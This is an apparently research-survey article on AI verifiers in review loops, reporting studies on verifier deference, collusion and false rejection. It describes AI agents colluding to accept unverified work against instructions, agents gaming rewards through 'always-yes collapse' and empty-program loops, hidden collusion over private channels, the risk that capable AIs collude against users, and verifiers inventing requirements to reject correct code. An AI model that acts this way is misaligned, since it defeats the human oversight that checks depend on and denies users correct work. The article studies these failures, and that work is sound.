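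These models could recognise the conflict, but they may not have noticed it when they gave the original verdict. Xu also relies on the dataset's labels for conflicting claims, which nobody has independently confirmed. Picking a side on mixed evidence is only similar to approving faulty code, but in both cases a model that makes a correct observation, or is capable of making it, can still give a verdict that doesn't reflect it.

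#### Pressure from a reply

In many loops the verifier also has to deal with a reply. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how the form of a disagreement affects a model's judgement, using multiple-choice questions from five datasets on which two models had given different answers. In one condition, a model answered and then received the other model's argument as a user's follow-up. In the other, the same model saw both answers side by side and chose between them. The eight models tested endorsed the opposing answer more often when it came as a follow-up.

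Objections with detailed reasoning made the models more likely to change their answers, even when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. Casual objections swayed them more than formal critiques did, even when the casual objections gave little or no justification. The original answers were right only about half the time, so changing an answer was often correct. The models are also at least a generation old, and the objections appeared to come from a user. Even so, the follow-up condition resembles a loop in which the verifier keeps its earlier rejection in the conversation and reads the generator's defence. The side-by-side condition is closer to a loop that gives each draft to a fresh verifier.

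#### Adversarial Review

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) observed this kind of surrender between two AI agents reviewing software. Their system has a main agent that writes code, a reviewer that looks for bugs in it, and a critic that checks the review. The critic judges whether each reported bug is real and looks for bugs the reviewer missed. It then agrees or disagrees with the reviewer, who revises the review in response, and they continue until they agree or reach five rounds. The main agent edits the code only after this exchange ends.

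To measure the quality of the reviews alone, Qiu and Gill ran the reviewer and critic on 100 real pull requests. Another model, GPT-5.2, compared the system's comments with those of the human reviewers. The score was F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the system's comments that match a human comment with the share of human comments that the system found.

In one case the reviewer approved a change that contained a bug. The critic found the bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered with a confident argument about the file in general and cited no code. The critic then agreed with the reviewer, and the final review omitted the bug. The system scored 0.286 on this pull request. MARS, a rival design in which three reviewers work without seeing each other's comments and a fourth agent combines them, caught the same bug and scored 0.667.

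The pressure to agree also led to false bug reports. On another pull request, the reviewer listed one real bug and two or three hedged suspicions. The critic endorsed all of them and added a speculative bug of its own, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. Qiu and Gill call both outcomes false consensus. Neither agent had written the code and nothing rewarded them for approving it, so the failure did not require collusion.

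Discussion between the reviewer and critic apparently made the reviews slightly worse. Over all 100 pull requests, the pair scored 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for two separate reviewers.

Qiu and Gill then changed only the prompts. The critic now had to agree, disagree and cite code that contradicted the reviewer, or raise a concern that it could not yet back with code. When the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise or drop the point. When the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that settled it. With these rules the system scored 0.533, the highest of the five.

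The demand for evidence may not explain the improvement, because the new prompt also told the reviewer to keep all its findings once the critic agreed, and to include any missed bug that the critic added. That last instruction alone would have kept the bug in the first case from being lost, whether or not anyone cited code. Qiu and Gill did not test the instructions separately.

The differences are also small. The revised system leads two separate reviewers by 0.030, and Qiu and Gill report no margins of error. They wrote the new prompt after studying failures on the same 100 pull requests they used to score it. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score measures resemblance to human comments, so it may penalise a system for reporting a real bug that the human reviewers missed.

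Interaction did help on other tasks. On 105 programming problems, the original version of *Adversarial Review* solved 87%, compared with 82% for MARS and 77% for both a single reviewer and no review. On SWE-bench Verified, it fixed 75.2% of the issues, compared with 71.6% without review. In one of these fixes, the reviewer at first accepted a patch that treated only the symptom. The critic objected, the reviewer agreed, and the resulting patch was the only one of three to pass the hidden tests. The readiness to agree that led to a missed bug in the earlier case helped here because the agent that gave way had been wrong.

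### Making a verifier stricter

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training models to be helpful, which led them to act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The company did not test this explanation, but it could explain why Cash, the supervisor, granted eight in nine requests for leniency after announcing strict profit margins. More forceful prompting eventually fixed some of Cash's faults.

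"Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent," according to the Anthropic article (QA is quality assurance). The engineer who built the web applications corrected this more systematically, by reading the verifier's logs, finding verdicts that differed from a human's, and rewriting the prompt to address them. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, but the verifier still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. The article gives no error rates before or after, so readers can't tell how many extra false rejections the stricter prompt caused.

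A separate verifier can be worth having even if it is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues gave a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, a fresh conversation and access to the running work, and let it run its own tests and report back to the coding agent. Across seven coding models, average accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points on the TerminalBench tasks and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the design. In one task, a coding agent had translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and its own checks had all passed. The verifier tested a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign where the COBOL program left it out, which broke the record format. The agent reproduced the fault and fixed it.

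Asking the coding agent to recheck its own work improved results on the TerminalBench tasks by 0.7 to 6.0 points, less than the separate verifier did. The versions of this recheck that rejected the work outright cost 60% to 76% more than no review, while the separate verifier cost 13% to 25% more. These gains measure finished work, not how many faulty solutions the verifier approved.

A verifier's usefulness also depends on the generator. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the code, the engineer at Anthropic found that the verifier caught significant problems throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, the verifier became unnecessary overhead on tasks the generator could already do reliably, but it still found missing features on harder ones. In a music program, for example, it caught a record button that switched on and off without capturing any sound.

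## When approval becomes collusion

In the failures described so far, a verifier doesn't look, misses the fault or gives way in an argument, and it gains nothing by approving. In some loops, though, the verifier benefits from a wrong approval. If both models earn a reward each time a job is finished, they both gain when the verifier passes the averaging function without running it on an empty list, and only the user is worse off.

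Two agents collude when they jointly depart from the checking rule in a way that benefits them or raises their reward and defeats the purpose of the check. They can collude without intending harm or making an explicit agreement.

### The four conditions

Approval is collusion only if it breaks a rule that the verifier received. If the instructions tell the verifier to run the function on an empty list before approving, approving without that run breaks the rule, even if the function works. The verifier doesn't have to intend to break the rule. If nobody gave the verifier the instruction, the omission is a fault in the loop's design.

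Both agents have to take part in the departure from their instructions. The generator might send a note that all tests passed instead of the test output, and the verifier might accept the note. Neither has to propose this. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied 45 pairs of agents that came to accept each other's work against their instructions. In 36 of the pairs, a model that searched the messages found no open agreement when the practice began. The other nine had agreed openly. For example, one agent wrote "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

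The departure has to benefit the pair or raise its reward, whatever the models' motives. For example, a verifier whose training rewarded approvals may approve everything without planning to deceive anyone.

Finally, whoever relies on the check has to lose by it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, build their definition around this loss. If *F* is the team's score on the task it is supposed to do, a coalition of two or more agents is collusive to degree Δ when

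*F*(normal operation) − *F*(with the coalition's choices) ≥ Δ.

This measure uses behaviour as evidence of collusion and does not test for intent. The loss alone can't distinguish collusion from incompetence, because two agents that make an honest mistake also lower the score.

### Three ways to approve the same fault

Suppose the averaging function still crashes on empty lists when it reaches the user. In one loop, both models missed the bug, perhaps because they were trained on similar examples. The verifier followed its instructions as well as it could and gained nothing by approving.

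In another loop, the verifier finds the crash but drops the objection after the generator replies confidently. This is deference, as when Qiu and Gill's critic gave way to the reviewer. The rules allow the generator to argue for its work, and neither model gains anything from the outcome.

Suppose the rule requires a test run and both models earn a point for every approved function. The generator reports that the tests passed but attaches no output. The verifier, which has earned points this way on earlier jobs, approves the function without running the tests. The models are colluding even if neither ever mentions the arrangement.

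Each case needs a different remedy. A reminder about empty lists would deal with the blind spot, and a fresh verifier that never reads the generator's defence would deal with the deference. Neither would reliably stop the colluding pair as long as approvals earn points.

### The owner, the supervisor and the worker

Economists studied this problem long before language models existed. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes pieces, some of which are faulty. The owner sees only that the pieces arrive, so the supervisor, a production engineer, inspects a sample and reports how many are bad. The owner would like to pay the worker less after a bad report, to encourage care.

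If the owner can see every payment, honest reports are cheap to obtain, since a supervisor on a fixed wage gains nothing by lying. The trouble starts when the worker can reward the supervisor in secret. Suppose a bad report would cost the worker 100, and the owner pays the supervisor a bonus of 30 for reporting faults. The worker can offer 60 for a clean report. The supervisor then receives 60 instead of 30, the worker loses 60 instead of 100, and the owner pays full price for faulty pieces. A side deal can benefit both of them whenever

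worker's gain from a false report > supervisor's reward for an honest one.

A bonus above 100 would rule out the deal, but it would also give the supervisor a reason to invent faults. With a fixed wage the right-hand side is zero, so even a small secret payment is enough. In Tirole's example, where the owner has no other way to learn about quality, the supervisor becomes useless and the owner does better not to hire one.

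The secret payment is usually not money. Tirole cites the sociologist Crozier's studies of two French state organisations, in which foremen mostly sided with their workers and outsiders found it hard to learn what went on in the workshops. Long relationships help sustain such coalitions, and Tirole gives this as one reason why organisations use consulting firms and move civil servants between posts. A supervisor becomes useful again if the owner can later observe something related to quality and tie the supervisor's pay to it.

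*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal that comes earlier, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to monitor. In a review loop, the equivalent would be a verifier that never runs the tests, whereas Tirole's supervisor is like one that runs them and hides a failure.

A generator normally has nothing to offer a verifier in exchange for approval. The collusion model therefore applies to a review loop only if something else, such as training, rewards the verifier more for approving than for honestly rejecting.

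### Training the generator and verifier together

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a high reward. If the verifier's verdict sets the reward and the same training also changes the verifier, the reward can rise because the generator writes better work or because the verifier becomes more lenient.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, found that training can make a model too lenient a judge of its own answers. One model both wrote answers and judged them against a checklist, and its reward was the share of items it judged satisfied. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 of training, while its reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", which at its extreme would mean that the model approves every answer.

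When a separate verifier stays fixed during training, the generator can raise its reward only by writing answers that the verifier already scores highly, though it may still learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Using checklists with separate verifiers, Dash and colleagues raised IFEval accuracy by up to 11.1 percentage points. To stabilise the single-model version, they also trained it on examples with known verdicts and penalised it for saying yes indiscriminately.

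Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *V1* that in naive joint training the generator and verifier "collude to maximize reward". They trained one model to write programs and to score pairs of programs from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). In the failure they call the empty solution loop, the model writes empty programs. These are easy to recognise as wrong, so the model earns a high reward for judging them correctly. Every verdict is accurate, but the programs are worthless. Collusion can therefore make a check fail even when the false acceptance rate is zero, if the verifier's reward depends on how easy the work is to judge.

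Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the verifier only on pairs that contained at least one correct program. They also had to stop the verifier from giving every program a score of 0.5, which guaranteed it half the reward. This was hedging rather than collusion, and they fixed it by giving no reward unless a score fell within 0.2 of the truth. Both remedies rely on test suites to establish which programs are correct. Across three programming benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way as both generator and verifier solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on its first attempt than one trained only to generate.

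*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a verifier without known answers. It had a model answer each maths problem 32 times and treated the most common answer as provisionally correct. It then trained the verifier to accept solutions with the most common answer and reject solutions with a rare one, using equal numbers of each. A verifier that approved everything would therefore be right only half the time. In three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, verification accuracy on one set of maths problems rose from 54–57% to 77–87%.

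The comparison method rewarded agreement with the most common answer and used no verifier. As one model's answers converged, the share of its rewards that were accurate fell from about 95% to about 80%, because some of the most common answers were wrong. When the verifier filtered out suspect answers, the share stayed above 90%. So rewarding agreement can reinforce a model's consistent errors even without a verifier to collude with.

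Older research on prover–verifier games trains a generator to write answers that a verifier can check. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that those verifiers train against known correct labels. The verifier therefore earns its reward by judging answers correctly, and loses reward if it approves a false one.

In most of these experiments a single model played both roles, so "joint" departure means that one training process changed both roles together. Off-the-shelf models in an ordinary review loop are not trained while they work, but they can still adapt to a reward if they keep a record of earlier jobs.

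### Two reviewers under an impossible rule

Cahyono tested this using a game design from earlier work by Shi and colleagues. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent tests a different Python function against its specification and records whether the function has a bug. Each agent then sends two messages of evidence, of at most 200 characters each, and accepts or rejects the other's work.

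Each agent must base its verdict on the other agent's complete log of tool calls. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit into the messages, so an agent can only follow this rule by rejecting the work. However, an agent earns 10 points for a correct verdict on the other's work, and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own work is correct. Because the work is usually correct, accepting it usually earns more points than rejecting it.

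After each episode, the agents see their reward and an explanation, and write a private reflection. Cahyono calls an episode collusive if both agents accept, and treats collusion as formed at the second such episode. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs at that point and resumed all 15 under each test condition, usually for three to five more episodes.

| Share of episodes in which both agents accepted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
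|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

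#### After the reward stops

Pairs needed a reward to start colluding but not to continue. Without one, they never accepted each other's work in the same episode. Yet most pairs that were already colluding carried on after agents read a notice at the start of each episode that "rewards are no longer paid" and that the rule was unchanged. GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate fell, but the drop appeared in only 8 of its 15 histories and could be chance. Deleting the instruction to maximise reward left that model's rate at 59%.

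Pairs that had openly agreed to accept each other's work stopped no sooner than pairs that hadn't. After the notice, pairs with an agreement colluded in every episode. Without an agreement, the DeepSeek pairs colluded in 100% of episodes and the Gemini pairs in 96%. There were only nine open agreements, too few to detect a moderate difference.

Cahyono cut off each history before the first mutual acceptance, when the agents' record contained mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. In the next episode, 88 of 90 verdicts were acceptances, so the agents were not simply repeating their earlier verdicts.

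The penalty is a weaker test than it looks, because each acceptance without the full log lost an agent 10 points, the same number a correct verdict earned. Accepting correct work without the full log therefore earned zero points, the same as wrongly rejecting it. In the supervisor model's terms, the penalty cancelled the direct gain from a forbidden acceptance, but an honest rejection was worth more than that acceptance only when the work was faulty. A larger penalty might have worked better. The audit message, which told agents that they had broken the rule, had a clear effect on GPT-6-Luna and a small one on the other two models.

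#### Replacing one of the pair

Cahyono also wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. With the reward stopped, the newcomers never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. The agents that kept their memory still accepted unverified work in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of their verdicts. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference.

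While the reward remained in place, the newcomers learned to accept. When one agent was experienced, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it formed again in 13 of 15 runs with an experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 without one. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, with or without an experienced partner.

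Pairing an experienced agent with a newcomer from a different model didn't prevent collusion. It formed again in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents in the same mixture of models were new. Collusion was more frequent with an experienced partner in all six combinations of models, but only two of the differences in how soon it formed were statistically clear. The newcomer's model made a large difference. DeepSeek joined in readily, while pairs of GPT-6-Luna and Gemini were the slowest to collude.

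#### What the agents remember

Wiping both the old messages and the private reflections ended the collusion in every history, but deleting only part of this memory often did not. Removing only the old messages stopped collusion completely in GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% in Gemini and left it at 100% in DeepSeek. Removing only the private reflections had little effect on any model.

In a small trial, five GPT-6-Luna pairs remembered only their last five episodes once the reward had stopped. They colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. With full memory, the rate was 72% in both periods. For this model, collusion seems to have depended on remembering the rewarded episodes.

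#### Making the rule possible to follow

Lifting the message limit was the most effective change. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and made Bob's work faulty for three episodes. Among agents with a history of collusion, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases, and Gemini accepted it in 2 of 45. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

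All of Bob's work was faulty in these episodes, so an agent that rejected everything would have done just as well. Still, agents that had been accepting nearly everything stopped immediately, even though the reward was still in place and there was no penalty.

#### Is it collusion or common sense?

Cahyono considers it a problem that the agents keep accepting summaries after the reward has stopped, and with a new partner, because the behaviour is then harder to justify. Cahyono agrees that accepting a summary is a reasonable adaptation to a rule that agents can't follow. It can also be defended on the grounds that rejecting everything would have made the review pointless and that a summary with specific test cases is reasonable evidence.

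This reply is only partly convincing. If an agent has learned that summaries are usually accurate, the summaries don't become less accurate when the points stop. A better case against the agents is that they were instructed to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". Pairs that had no reward followed that policy, so the agents could understand it, and the reward changed whether they obeyed it.

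The rewarded pairs met three of the four conditions. They broke a rule, did so jointly and earned more by it. The fourth condition, a loss to someone, is less certain because most of the work was correct and the main results count unverified acceptances, not accepted work that was faulty. Someone relying on the verdicts did lose the assurance that the other agent had checked the log. Once the reward stopped, the agents no longer gained by accepting, so their continued acceptance was, strictly speaking, a habit left over from collusion.

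Further trials with GPT-6-Luna suggest that the agents were willing to bend one impossible rule but had little loyalty to each other. When an auditor asked whether the full log had arrived, colluding agents answered truthfully 60 times out of 60, although this lost their partner 10 points. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour in return for an earlier acceptance, the agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

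The game also differs from an ordinary review loop because Alice and Bob review each other, so each has a verdict to offer in return. An ordinary verifier has no work of its own under review. The three models are small, and nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of task. In a trial on database searches with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, the notice that rewards had stopped reduced collusion to 1 episode in 25. Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, and slower pairs might have stopped colluding more easily.

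### Plans that agents don't carry out

Cahyono counted the models' verdicts rather than their promises, and Nakamura and colleagues show why that matters. In their COLOSSEUM tests, teams of agents shared out software jobs, scheduled hospital patients or arranged meetings. Each team had a joint score to maximise, and its agents discussed the task before acting. The researchers gave two agents a private channel and measured whether those two did better relative to the rest of the team. Separately, an AI judge rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

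When the two agents were told to maximise their combined reward, their relative advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, and the judge's rating of how suspicious their messages were rose by at least a point in 15 of 19. But the two measures were barely correlated (−0.14), so models with more suspicious messages did not tend to have agents that gained more. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude in text but often choose actions that are not collusive.

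The agents may coordinate badly or lack the power to carry out a plan. In the hospital task, a coalition usually achieved its aim if it included the agent that controlled supplies. Coalitions of department agents had fewer useful actions. When one such coalition, running on Kimi-K2-Instruct, was told to damage the team's score, the score fell only slightly.

Actions can also look collusive when the messages don't. Without any instruction to collude, the two agents' advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, while the judge's rating rose by a point or more in only 2. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this as hidden collusion, but the evidence is weak because any increase above zero counted, and about half of the models would show one by chance. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate honestly, and the researchers acknowledge they can't fully separate this from the effect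 of secrecy.

For a review loop, this means that whether the required test ran is better evidence of checking than the models' messages are. The verifier may still check the work after a model proposes waving it through, and it may skip the check even when the transcript shows no sign of collusion.

### Whether designers can make collusion hard

If future AI systems far more capable than people check each other, they might recognise a common interest and collude against their users. Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building AI as a collection of separate services, maintains that designers can readily avoid this. One objection is that dividing an AI into services either loses what makes it intelligent or leaves the whole problem in one service. Drexler answers that his argument sets no limit on how intelligent the systems are. He claims that collusion between them is fragile under conditions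 that are natural to set up.

Critics reply that very capable systems would look for any arrangement that left them all better off, including ones their designers had not foreseen. Making one system search for another's faults might not prevent this. Two systems have nothing to gain by cooperating only if their aims are exactly opposed, so that any benefit to one is an equal loss to the other. If both prefer even one outcome their users would reject, they have a reason to cooperate. As in the supervisor model, a side deal needs a gain large enough to share.

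A scheme is also more likely to be exposed when many systems are involved, because their small independent chances of exposing it add up, as they do in repeated reviews of the same fault. A lone verifier offers only one such chance. Some people who find Drexler's case persuasive therefore think it requires large groups and careful design, and that two very capable systems left to themselves probably would collude. Adding systems helps less if they are copies of one model, because they might all make the same choice.

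Neither side has a proof, and Cahyono's experiments hardly test the question because their agents were small models adapting to a reward. The results give some support to both sides. Newcomers with no shared history did not join in the collusion when there was no reward, as Drexler's view would suggest. When the reward continued, most of them learned to collude within five episodes, even with a partner from another company.

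## Why verifiers reject correct work

A verifier can also reject correct work, which sends a good draft back for a revision that may make it worse.

### What counts as a false rejection

A rejection is false only if the work meets the requirement as written, as the guarded averaging function does. If the task had not said what to do with an empty list, a verifier that rejected the unguarded version for crashing would have a fair objection, because the requirement would be unclear. The fix would be to ask the user what they want.

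Benchmarks count some correct rejections as errors because the answer key is wrong. One task in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, the reference solution returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, another widely used set of Python problems, are wrong.

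### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python programs, each with the requirement it was supposed to meet. The models could not run tests. Each requirement had one program labelled correct and one labelled buggy. One prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for a fix as well.

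With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs. Asking for an explanation raised this to 58.5%, and also asking for a fix raised it to 73.2%. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate fell from 2.4% to zero. Across all five models and three benchmarks, the average false rejection rate rose from 41.9% with the shortest prompt to 60.7% with the fullest, while the average false acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

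One possible reason is that a request to explain and repair a program implies that something is wrong with it, and models tend to accept the premise of a request. However, under the fullest prompt, the model had to provide a fix only if its verdict was no, so the prompt did not state that there was a fault. Jin and Chen think that richer prompts make models search harder for problems and reject more readily. They did not test the two explanations against each other.

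Models may also invent requirements. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% added a requirement, 13.2% claimed an error at a boundary, such as stopping one item too early, and 11.7% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. These are the models' stated objections, which may not be what caused the rejections, and the rejections were false only if the programs were correctly labelled.

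### A replication with corrected labels

In November 2026, Sabry Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models from six companies. The replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reused the original programs and prompts and added Java translations of the HumanEval problems. Farrag first checked the labels by running the programs against the strongest public tests, then settled disputed labels by comparing the programs with their written requirements.

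| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

All six models rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix. The increase was 5.4 percentage points on the audited labels (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7) and 2.2 points on the adjudicated labels (1.1 to 3.2), compared with 18.8 points in the original results. In each case, the rejection rate rose by a similar factor, about 1.4 to 1.6. The newer models approved only about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt.

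#### How bad labels inflated the rates

The MBPP tests in the original study never ran. Each one defined a checking function containing three assertions, statements that stop the program if a result is wrong, but nothing called that function. For the averaging function, a shortened version would look like this:

```
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([2, 4, 9]) == 5
```

Python stores the test but doesn't run it unless a further line, `check(average)`, calls it. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 labelled correct and 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag ran the assertions, 26 of the 533 failed and none of the buggy programs passed. The 533 entries contained only 91 distinct programs. Eight programs that failed the stronger tests made up 46 of the entries, so rejecting one of them could count as several errors.

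Some programs that passed the audit were defective. Farrag examined the 135 supposedly correct programs that had passed the audit but that at least one model had rejected under the fullest prompt. Of these, 77 were defective, 29 had ambiguous requirements, and six kept an earlier classification. The check found no defect in the other 23. It was the first to confirm a defect in 39 of the 77 defective programs, though a model that rejected the program had already identified the defect in 29 of those 39. In total, the adjudication found 79 defective programs among those that had passed the audit.

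Some of these defects would rarely matter in practice, such as a Java program's failure on numbers too large for their type. If programs with only this kind of defect count as correct, the false rejection rates are 5.0% and 8.7%. The adjudicated rates may also be slightly too low, because the search concentrated on rejected programs and probably missed defects in accepted ones. On the other hand, they still include objections to ambiguous requirements as false rejections.

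Bad labels explain only part of the gap between the two studies. Under the original labels, errors included, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct when given the fullest prompt, compared with 60.7% for the older models. The models, sampling settings and means of access all changed at once, so Farrag could not separate their effects. More capable models probably account for some of the difference. In an additional test using the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs under the fullest prompt, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

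Even a low false rejection rate can produce many false alarms when most work is correct. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, then at the adjudicated rates a verifier given the fullest prompt would reject 9.9 buggy programs and 5.3 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be false. If 30 were buggy, about an eighth of its rejections would be false.

### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen also tried to catch false rejections with a filter that runs the verifier's proposed fix. Suppose a verifier rejects the guarded averaging function and proposes replacing `if not numbers` with `if len(numbers) == 0`. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on further inputs that a model generates. Both versions pass and return the same results, so the fix was unnecessary and the filter changes the rejection to an approval. It also approves the code if only the original passes.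 If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the verifier reconsiders up to twice.

In the original study, the filter cut average false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms. False acceptance rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model on any benchmark. But the filter relied on the benchmarks' tests, and a team reviewing new code may have no comparable tests.

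Farrag found that the filter worked about as well using only the examples in the written requirement. On the audited Python programs, the filter with the full tests reversed 62 of 195 false rejections, 39 of them because the fix and the original gave the same outputs on the generated inputs. Many of the other rejections were actually justified. In 64 cases, the fix and the original gave different outputs for an input that the requirement allowed. The requirement supported the fix in 57 of those cases and the original in two.

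Showing the models what a program returned on the requirement's examples helped less. It reduced false rejection under the fullest prompt by 1.5 points on the audited labels and by 0.4 points on the adjudicated labels, where the interval included zero. One likely reason is that the examples often didn't include the disputed inputs, such as very large integers or negative numbers.

The proposed fixes could also do harm. Of 406 fixes to programs with audited "correct" labels, 71 (17.5%) failed the tests or did not run. After Farrag excluded the programs later shown to be defective, 35 of the remaining 121 fixes (28.9%, 95% interval 14.1% to 43.7%) failed the tests or did not run.

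A verifier that can run code may still not test its own objection. Farrag had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review the audited HumanEval programs. It approved none of the buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%), compared with an average of 8.8% for the six models without tools. The agent issued commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. Running the fix can show that it works, but does not test whether the original program had the supposed fault.

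### Hardware designs and the order of the answer

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and buggy hardware modules written in the hardware description language Verilog. The models saw one module at a time with its specification and could not simulate it. Eleven of them each approved at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. The share of correct modules rejected varied far more, from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

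The models rejected correct Verilog modules for three recurring reasons. They misapplied the language's rules, for example by claiming that a calculation would lose digits even though Verilog widens it automatically. They invented requirements about timing or resets, and they objected to legal constructs from a newer version of the language. All 12 models also rejected one module that the benchmark had wrongly labelled correct. For one combination of inputs, the specification required a 1, but the reference module produced a 0.

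Models also invent requirements when they write checking programs. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write these programs for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the programs accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions but rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. For one banking task, a model listed the tools a solution could use but left out a permitted read-only query, and its program rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own test solution did not use that query, so running the program on it could not reveal the mistake.

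#### Reasons before the verdict

Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, which led some models to contradict themselves. Gemma 4 approved a module, then worked through its logic in the explanation and concluded that it was buggy. Jin and Chen had seen the reverse in GPT-4o. In 93% of its 61 self-contradictory answers, it rejected a program that its explanation described as correct.

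Mahmud then asked for a step-by-step check before the verdict. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 53.5% to 18.4% and Gemma 4's from 38.6% to 15.8%. Asking these models for the same check after the verdict did not improve their accuracy on average. Checking first also raised false acceptance for two of them, from 1.8% to 8.8% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.6% to 14.0% for GPT-4.1 mini. Results for models that already reasoned at length changed little.

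This result helps account for Jin and Chen's finding that explanations made verdicts worse. Their prompts also asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a model that wrote nothing before its verdict could not use the explanation to improve it.

Asking again rarely corrects a wrong verdict. Mahmud collected five verdicts per module from each of three models, and each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules. GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 of the 228 modules and gave mixed verdicts on 16. Most of its errors were therefore persistent, and persistent errors can keep a review loop from settling.

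### Checking the verifier's criticisms

A verifier can reject faulty work for a false reason. In one of Mahmud's cases, a module's reset violated the specification. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, but blamed a legal line of code and never mentioned the reset. In a review loop, the generator would then change the wrong thing. Across all 12 models, 94% of correct rejections identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

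Training can encourage this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and give it a score *s′* of 0, 0.5 or 1. If experts had given the proof a score of *s*, the verifier's reward for accuracy was

1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

If the experts gave a flawed proof 0.5, a verifier that also gave it 0.5 would earn the full reward even if every problem it listed was imaginary.

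Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's criticisms and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to do the same, based on whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score backed by worthless criticism could receive no reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

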